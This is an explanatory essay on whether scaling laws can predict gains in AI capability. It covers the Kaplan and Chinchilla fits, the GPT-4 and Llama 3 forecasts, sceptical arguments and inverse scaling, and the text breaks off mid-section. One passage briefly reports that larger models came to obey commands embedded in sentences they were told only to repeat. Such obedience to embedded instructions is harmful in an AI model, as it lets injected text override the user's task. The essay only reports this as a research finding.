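# Can scaling laws predict further gains in AI intelligence?

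## What scaling laws predict, and the argument against relying on them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of its training data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers fit the formula to many small, cheap training runs and use it to estimate how well a larger one will perform. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge collections of text by predicting how each passage continues.

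According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new network designs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both credited the discovery of scaling laws with the shift to very large systems. Forecasters now often extrapolate either scaling laws or rising test scores beyond the existing data, and they conclude that models will keep getting more intelligent. Critics reply that scaling laws describe prediction error, which is not the same as intelligence.

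### Loss, parameters and compute

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is its average error at this task over a test passage, so lower is better. The error for each token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, with the minus sign dropped. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

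In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss falls as three quantities increase. These are the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers inside the model (N), the number of tokens in the training text (D), and the training compute (C). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C is about 6 × N × D.

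Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.89 again. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate.

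### What Kaplan and Hoffmann measured

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power law in each of three resources when neither of the others was in short supply. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred million) and the parameter trend over six. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

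Loss falls with impressive regularity as compute increases, but it falls slowly. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers did roughly this. GPT-3 from OpenAI, Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs and Gopher from DeepMind had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

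*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. During training, developers gradually shrink the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the best schedule for doing so depends on the length of the run. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using one schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so understated what a small amount of data could do. Hoffmann's team also used larger models, because they noticed a slight bend in the curve that doesn't show up in very small models.

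To test the new rule, the team used Gopher's compute budget to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the team's fixed-budget experiments, so the result supported the rule well beyond the range of those experiments, though the team acknowledged that it was a single comparison between two models.

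This episode is a caution as well as a success, because the 2020 curves had fitted their own data very well.

 They misled developers for two years because every run behind them shared a setting that should have varied.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and the published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The middle term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

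Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.86.

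The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Whether that is a small gain for ten times the money depends on what a model must learn to achieve it, which the formula doesn't describe.

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no increase in parameters or data can remove. Text is not fully predictable. Many words could reasonably follow "She opened the door and saw", so even a perfect predictor would have to divide probability among them. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains after a predictor has learned everything it can about the text. E depends on the collection of text and on how developers split it into tokens. It limits how well anything can predict that text, but it does not set a maximum for intelligence.

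Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it from how the curve bends, and the estimate is sensitive to how they fit the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82 and a much steeper data term. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the results differed because their own fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, since Hoffmann's paper printed the data exponent as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. Besiroglu estimated that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

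| Constants | Parameters and tokens | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 221 billion, 4.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

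The correction did not change the practical advice. Under the refitted formula, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The correction matters more for long-range forecasts. At Chinchilla's size, the two versions' predicted losses differ by only 0.04, but the remaining room for improvement, measured as the loss above the floor, is 0.25 with the original constants and 0.16 with the new ones.

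The same weakness appears in later work on other data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each to 128 runs of very small models. The fits agreed near the data and extrapolated well across one order of magnitude, but their estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. Predictions also depend on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula against a newer one on the runs farthest from the fitted data. The two did about equally well when fitted to the full set of runs, but when fitted to a restricted subset, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the newer formula's.

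There is also no settled theory of why loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason as still unclear. Without such a theory, someone who extends a loss curve must rely mostly on the curve itself to judge when the trend will fail, whereas a physicist can usually say under what conditions a law of motion will fail.

### From a loss curve to a claim about intelligence

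An argument that runs from a scaling law to a forecast of greater intelligence has to take four steps:

- Compute to loss: more compute, sensibly divided between parameters and tokens, lowers the loss. Kaplan and Hoffmann measured this step, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 later tested it in public.
- Loss to task score: a model with lower loss does better on particular tasks, or on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.
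- Task score to general ability: a model that scores higher on benchmarks is also more capable at work that no benchmark contains.
- Past trend to future trend: whatever has held so far goes on holding, including the supply of money, chips and text.

Chinchilla shows that a model with lower loss can score higher on most tasks and still score lower on some. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but scored 32% in college mathematics against Gopher's 37%, and also did worse in formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. A gap of a few points in one subject may be noise, but nobody could have predicted these results from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores from scale as a challenge.

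Inferring general ability from task scores raises a different problem, which psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers have to assess this by comparing scores with performance outside the test, because more compute cannot settle it.

People most often confuse scaling laws with trends over time at the last step. A scaling law relates loss to resources for one family of models with one training method. It gives the expected result of a run of a certain size, but not when that run will happen. A trend over time plots the best score by date. It combines the effects of greater scale and better methods, and it continues only if developers keep increasing scale and improving methods.

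Chinchilla shows the difference between a trend over time and a scaling law. It used the same compute as Gopher and scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Its score looks like ordinary progress when plotted by date, but it sits above the old line when plotted by compute, because the method had changed. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022. Scores can therefore rise faster than a scaling law predicts when methods improve, and they can stall while the scaling law still holds if nobody pays for a larger training run.

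### The sceptical argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave a widely read version of the case against in June 2024, in "AI scaling myths", an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Scaling laws describe loss, and loss is not intelligence.
2. The abilities that people care about appear in jumps, and no law governs when the next one will come.
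3. Benchmark scores mislead, because a high score is not the same as usefulness in the world.
4. So nobody can extend the curves to forecast how intelligent future models will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute the scaling curves, and they call the improvement "truly striking in its predictability". But the improvement is in loss, which they write is more or less irrelevant to the people who use a model. They argue that users care about emergent abilities, where smaller models perform near chance level and larger ones perform well above it. Scale has brought new abilities so far, but they see no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue indefinitely.

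The premise about loss is true by definition, and people who are optimistic about scaling accept it too. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* reports hearing nothing from inside the laboratories to suggest that the laws were failing, but it also notes that test loss need not track performance. The strength of the argument depends on how closely loss and performance move together in practice, which has to be measured.

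The premise about jumps is easier to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that emergent abilities would become predictable if researchers found a measure that changes smoothly, though they think such measures are hard to find. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related argument against believers in scaling. They distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. An experiment could refute the weak hypothesis, but they argue that no result could count against the strong one, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

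The essay briefly accuses enthusiasts of confusing benchmark performance with real-world usefulness. Later problems with the programming test SWE-bench Verified made this easier to argue. But this premise is in tension with the essay's premise about jumps, because most of the evidence for jumps comes from benchmarks, and anyone who distrusts benchmark scores has less reason to trust a sudden rise in one.

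Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that companies were already using all the readily available text and that getting more would be increasingly expensive. Poorer text also makes scaling laws less reliable. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that a standard scaling law, fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters trained on text of mixed quality, some of it repeated, underestimated the loss of models of up to 7 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor add that trends can end for reasons outside the technology. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that faster clocks were no longer worthwhile, and airliners stopped getting faster once the market came to value fuel economy, though the earlier data showed no sign of either change.

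That last point is a better reason for uncertainty than for pessimism. If a trend line shows no sign of a coming plateau, it also gives no reason to expect one soon, and the essay accepts that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. Its firmest claim is the narrower one that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone" will lead to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. That claim is about scaling without new methods, whereas a forecast based on a trend over time doesn't depend on methods staying the same.

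### The case for relying on the curves

Defenders of extrapolation argue that a pattern that has held through a hundred-million-fold increase in compute deserves some trust for the next factor of ten, even without a theory to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, and other researchers found similar laws for images, video and mathematics. A small fall in loss also doesn't have to mean a small gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to economic growth, which looks smooth in aggregate even though particular inventions lie behind it.

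Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made an older argument from seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, that this helped for a while and then plateaued, and that general methods with more computation eventually outperformed them. In 1997, massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced hand-built models of the vocal tract and of the edges of objects. The lesson is bitter because the successful approach owes so little to researchers' ideas about how thinking works.

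Sutton's history is evidence against the sceptical view that progress will stop until somebody has a deep new insight about the mind. It gives less support to any particular scaling curve, because the essay predates Kaplan's paper and contains no formula. The two methods Sutton thought could scale without limit were search and learning in general, not the prediction of human text. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues for agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". A person can therefore believe the bitter lesson and still doubt that larger language models are the way to apply it.

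Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the boldest version of the claim in *Three Observations* in February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that continued spending brings predictable gains. By that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The Chinchilla formula instead predicts smaller and smaller reductions in loss. Starting from Chinchilla's size, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. Both could be true if a given reduction in loss adds more intelligence as the loss falls, but neither Kaplan nor Hoffmann measured the relation between loss and intelligence. Altman's next observation, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, is a trend over time.

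### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a developer can forecast a large model's loss, and to some extent its average performance over many tasks, but not which specific abilities it will have. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day. One task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

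In published results, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, and the full model scored 60%. Some researchers have since questioned how many such jumps reflect the model rather than the scoring. Even if a better measure showed smooth improvement in every case, a developer in 2020 who had only the loss curve would not have known to expect a model that could do three-digit addition.

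Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can give a language model any input, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Better scaling curves would not remove this difficulty, because researchers can only extrapolate scores on tests that someone has thought to write.

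For a company deciding whether to pay for a larger model, a prediction of overall improvement may be enough. Ganguli and colleagues thought that scaling laws lower the risk of such investments, because larger models tend to improve across the board. Specific abilities, which are harder to predict, matter more to someone asking whether a future model could carry out original research or help with a cyberattack. The disagreement about predicting intelligence is partly about what intelligence is. If it is something like an average over many tasks, a smooth curve might track it. But if it depends on a few abilities that appear late, the average could rise steadily for years and give little warning of them.

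## GPT-4: a large model forecast from small ones

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Before training finished, OpenAI used only much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's final loss and its success on a set of programming problems. Both forecasts were close, and they are still the best-known test of whether a developer can predict what a very large model will do before building it.

OpenAI wanted to forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models because a training run of that size is too expensive to repeat, so engineers can't tune it by trial and error. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had spent two years rebuilding its training software, with GPT-3.5 as a test run that exposed several bugs. It wanted a system in which whatever worked at small scale would also work at large scale. If GPT-4's final loss had been far from the prediction, that would have suggested that something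 in the software or the method had stopped working as the scale increased.

### The loss forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a formula for the loss (L) at a given training compute (C):

L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss, written E in the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI's formula has one term for compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. This works only if the developer divides compute between the two consistently.

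The irreducible term, or floor, matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. In an invented example, a small model has a loss of 3.0, at a point on the curve where ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. If there is no floor and the trend continues, a model with 10,000 times the compute will have a loss of 1.89. If the floor is 1.5 and the curve has the same slope at the starting point, the loss will be 2.10. A forecaster has to choose between the two curves, even though they are hard to tell apart near the small model.

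OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained by the same method as GPT-4 with up to 10,000 times less compute. It measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training set, so the model could not have memorised it. GPT-4's final loss matched the curve's prediction. OpenAI showed the match on a chart but did not publish the fitted constants, the model's size or the training data, so nobody outside the company can redo the fit.

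### The HumanEval forecast

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. For each one, the model reads a description of a Python function and writes the code, which a program then tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests.

Pass rates don't follow a power law directly, since they can't rise above 100%. OpenAI instead found an approximate power law in the average logarithm of the pass rate:

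−average[ln(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. Suppose k is such that the left-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute, and that one model solves a problem 10% of the time. Halving the logarithm of a number gives the logarithm of its square root, so a model with ten times the compute would solve the problem about 32% of the time (the square root of 0.10), and one with a hundred times the compute would solve it about 56% of the time.

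| Training compute, relative to the starting model | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1/10 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 75% |

This method is hard to apply when success is very rare, as the top of the table shows. At one hundredth of the compute, the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and at one thousandth it would succeed once in 100 million. A researcher who makes a few hundred attempts will record no successes, and because zero has no logarithm, the problem can't be included in the fit. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems for this reason.

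It sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. Sorting helps because the average logarithm of the pass rates can be far from their ordinary average, which is the score people usually quote. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, its ordinary average is 25%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of only 2.2%. The two figures are closer when the problems in a group are about equally hard.

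OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. One possible explanation is that this formula, unlike the one for loss, has no floor, so it predicts pass rates approaching 100%. If a problem's description is ambiguous, even an excellent programmer would sometimes get it wrong, and GPT-4's pass rate would fall short of the prediction. This shortfall would appear first on the easy problems.

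Some later accounts overstate the result. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. That figure applies to the loss forecast, while the forecast for the programming problems used about a thousandth.

### Two attempts by other developers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team led by a group at Tsinghua University, published a test of the idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. To avoid scores of zero, they let each small model keep attempting a problem until it passed, up to about 100,000 times, which let them measure success rates of around one in 100,000. They then predicted the HumanEval score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion.

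The prediction was 5.987% and the true score was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. This was the most accurate of four such predictions. On a second series of models, the error was about 3% for HumanEval and about 2% and 19% for two other tasks. Fitting a separate curve to each problem reduced the error, since a single curve for the whole benchmark overshot by 9% on the first series and 21% on the second. Hu's team trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so predicting the 2.4-billion-parameter model meant extrapolating to only about two and a half times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

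Hu and colleagues also found that on five of eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, success grew faster with model size than their scaling law allows. They could fit a more complicated curve to these results afterwards, but they did not claim to have predicted them.

Meta attempted a longer extrapolation for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. As Meta's Llama team explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the forecast had two steps:

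1. From compute to likelihood. The team trained small models with up to 10^22 operations each and fitted a line relating training compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answer (strictly, its negative logarithm, adjusted for scale).
2. From likelihood to accuracy. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that quantity to the share of questions a model gets right. It used the same small models along with the older Llama 2 family.

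Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. Meta reported that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final accuracy, but did not state the size of the error in the text.

This is good evidence for the first step. The second step was easier than the headline suggests. The largest Llama 2 model had used about one fiftieth of Llama 3's compute, so the curve from likelihood to accuracy had to extend across a factor of fifty rather than several thousand. Scores on ARC Challenge were also close to the maximum. After further training to follow instructions, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% and the 70-billion-parameter one 94.8%. An S-shaped curve is almost flat near the top, so even a poor estimate of the likelihood would have produced a decent estimate of the accuracy.

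Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct option 30% probability will choose it if no other option gets more than 25%, but not if another gets 40%. A later reanalysis of 46 test tasks found that forecasts from small models to larger ones often fail, so the successes of OpenAI and Meta should not be taken as typical.

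### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI named one task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In "hindsight neglect", a model reads about a person who accepted a bet and has to judge whether that was the right decision. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins the $5. The decision was still bad, because the bet loses $46.70 on average.

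The ten worked examples before the question are misleading. Their answers are all correct, but every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. A model can therefore get every example right by looking only at how the bet turned out, but that method gives the wrong answer to the real question.

Accuracy on this task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell again with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 100%, although the earlier trend suggested it would do even worse than GPT-3.5.

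Hindsight neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that entrants could not have tailored their tasks to. Eleven tasks won third prizes. The organisers did not award the $100,000 grand prize, because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world.

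McKenzie's team suggested four causes. Larger models memorize familiar text more strongly, so they are more likely to finish a famous quotation in the usual way when told to end it differently. They also imitate human mistakes, including errors of logic, more closely. Worked examples can mislead them, as in hindsight neglect. Finally, they sometimes complete an easier task that resembles the one they were given. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, small models guess, while larger ones answer the easier question of what a beagle is and choose "dog".

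This last cause may explain how a falling curve could turn back up. A small model can do neither the easy task nor the real one, so it scores near chance. A medium-sized model does the easy task and scores below chance. A large enough model processes the word "not" correctly, so its score rises. Researchers call this fall and rise U-shaped scaling.

Wei, Kim and colleagues had found this pattern a few months before GPT-4's release, in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). They ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse with size on only four. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on those four levelled off or turned upwards. But Wei's team did not regard the tasks as solved, because on many of them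 the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

Results for GPT-4 are available on six of the tasks, and they do not line up with PaLM's:

| Task | Trend across PaLM sizes | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindsight neglect | U-shaped | 100% |
| Drawing a valid logical inference | U-shaped | Nearly perfect |
| Algebra after repetitive examples | Rising | Nearly perfect |
| Choosing useful new information | Falling | Good |
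| Breaking a repeated pattern | Falling | Mixed |
| Giving a famous phrase a new ending | U-shaped | Below chance |

On the famous phrases, PaLM's performance had begun to improve again at the largest size, yet GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. A reversal in one family of models was therefore a poor predictor of what would happen in another. McKenzie and colleagues also doubted whether GPT-4 belonged on the same curve as its predecessors, because little is known about how OpenAI trained it. A change in training method, as well as scale, might have contributed to its jump to 100% on hindsight neglect.

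Trends can also reverse from improvement to decline. One winning task asks the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands inside them. Models improved at this up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the commands they were supposed to ignore.

### Inverse scaling in 2026

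Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some questions in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with more than 70 billion, by a mean of 28.4 percentage points.

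Some of those 115 problems probably made the list by chance. Hakim counted a problem whenever the small models' average was higher than the large models', then measured the gap on the same answers used to select it, which tends to exaggerate the gap. In a more informative follow-up experiment, Hakim asked a selection of the models to answer briefly, and the gap on these problems shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems from two of the five benchmarks, but brevity made no real difference on reading comprehension. Much of the inverse scaling seems to have come from large models writing long responses that led them away from correct answers. This would also fit with *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), where researchers built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

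Models that read images show a similar pattern. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared larger and smaller models from four families on narrow categories of question. The smaller model was clearly ahead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, though total scores still mostly rose with size. A few of the most dramatic cases involve a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion at a time, so it is debatable whether it counts as the larger one. But about half of the cases remained when Saxena's team excluded models of that type.

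The direction of a trend can even depend on how researchers score the models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When a simulated epidemic was about to turn, the more capable models gave worse forecasts, because they identified the exponential growth and extended it too confidently. The more capable models did better when steady linear growth was followed by a crash. The failure appeared when the researchers scored the full range of values in a model's forecast, but not when they scored only whether the model had correctly predicted that a value would pass a certain threshold.

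### How much the forecast proves

OpenAI used smaller models to accurately predict, across a factor of 1,000 in compute, how often GPT-4 would succeed at writing working programs. This supports the case for trusting scaling curves and counters the objection that scaling laws describe only loss. Meta's result makes it less likely that OpenAI was just lucky.

Sceptics can reply that OpenAI chose the tasks, set aside the hardest problems and published the forecast together with the outcome. A company has little reason to publicise a failed forecast, and outsiders don't know how many other measures OpenAI tried. OpenAI also published no forecast of the results that attracted the most attention, such as GPT-4's score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

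The sceptics' objections do little to weaken the loss forecast, which follows the same kind of curve that other laboratories had already measured. They are stronger against the HumanEval forecast. That forecast succeeded on problems that small models could already solve occasionally, so it is evidence that a weak ability will improve at a predictable rate. It is much less useful for predicting abilities that small models lack entirely.

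Both GPT-4 forecasts also assumed that the training method would stay the same. This was reasonable at the time, even for the finished product, because OpenAI believed that GPT-4's abilities came mainly from pre-training and found that later training on human feedback did not improve its exam results. If a model gains much of its ability after pre-training, a forecast based on pre-training compute would miss that gain.

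## Forty-six test tasks: how often small models predict larger ones

OpenAI and Meta each published forecasts for tasks they had chosen themselves. A fairer test needs many tasks, including awkward ones, and many models trained in a similar way at different sizes. An academic collaboration built such a collection of tasks and models. One team used it to forecast the average score over 17 tasks almost exactly, but another looked at all 46 tasks separately and found that fewer than half improved predictably.

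### From loss to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They trained many of them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, up to 640 tokens per parameter instead of about 20. Developers often do this because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

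Their forecasts have two steps. A formula like Chinchilla's gives the loss (L) for a planned training run, and a second formula converts that loss into the average share of questions the model will get wrong:

Error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are positive constants fitted to smaller models. With invented values of 0.90 for ε, 2.5 for k and 0.7 for γ, a loss of 3.0 gives an error rate of 59%, a loss of 2.5 gives 47%, and a loss of 2.0 gives 28%. The first drop of 0.5 in loss removes 13 percentage points of error and the second removes 18. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but under this formula the same reduction in loss removes more error when the loss is lower. Average scores may therefore level off more slowly than the loss.

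Gadre's team predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using experiments that together took 300 times less compute than training that model. Predicting task scores required experiments with more compute, only 20 times less than the target model's. The table gives the prediction errors for models with 6.9 billion parameters, as a percentage of the true error rate.

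| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | HellaSwag (endings for a passage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

With an error of 80%, the forecast for a model that got 30% of the questions wrong would have been 54% or 6%. So the method that predicted the average almost perfectly was close to useless for HellaSwag, and Gadre and colleagues left accurate forecasts for single tasks to future work.

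Even the result for the average depended on two choices. The first was to include only the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 0.154 billion parameters had scored 10 points or more above chance. This is a sensible way to exclude noise, but it also excludes tasks that small models can't do at all. The second was to include one fairly large model, with 1.4 billion parameters, in the fit. Without it, the error on the RedPajama forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

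### The tasks that did not follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same models and examined all 46 tasks in the original collection. They plotted each task's score against loss and checked whether the points lay close to a straight line, if necessary after a simple transformation such as taking the exponential of the loss. On 18 tasks (39%) they did. The other 28 fell into five groups:

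- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss improves, as in the inverse scaling contest.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** the score tends to improve, but the points scatter widely around the trend.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays low and then climbs steeply, in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

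More training runs and test questions could reveal the trend in a noisy task, and slightly larger models could show where a breakthrough begins. Nonmonotonic tasks are harder to forecast, because results from models below the turning point don't show that the trend will reverse.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which a simple curve fit the models' results. Larger models do better on more tasks than that, including the breakthrough tasks and most of the noisy ones. The figure also depends on the range of models tested. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, so a hard task on which all of them were guessing would show no trend, even if a model ten times the size could do it. On the other hand, the test was lenient in one respect, because fitting a curve to existing results is easier than forecasting new ones.

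The 17 tasks that Gadre's team averaged included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Lourie and colleagues classed its curve as nonmonotonic. An average can therefore be smooth even when it includes some tasks with irregular curves.

### The same task with a different curve

Researchers measure loss on a validation text, which the model did not see in training. Lourie's team showed that using a different validation text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better.

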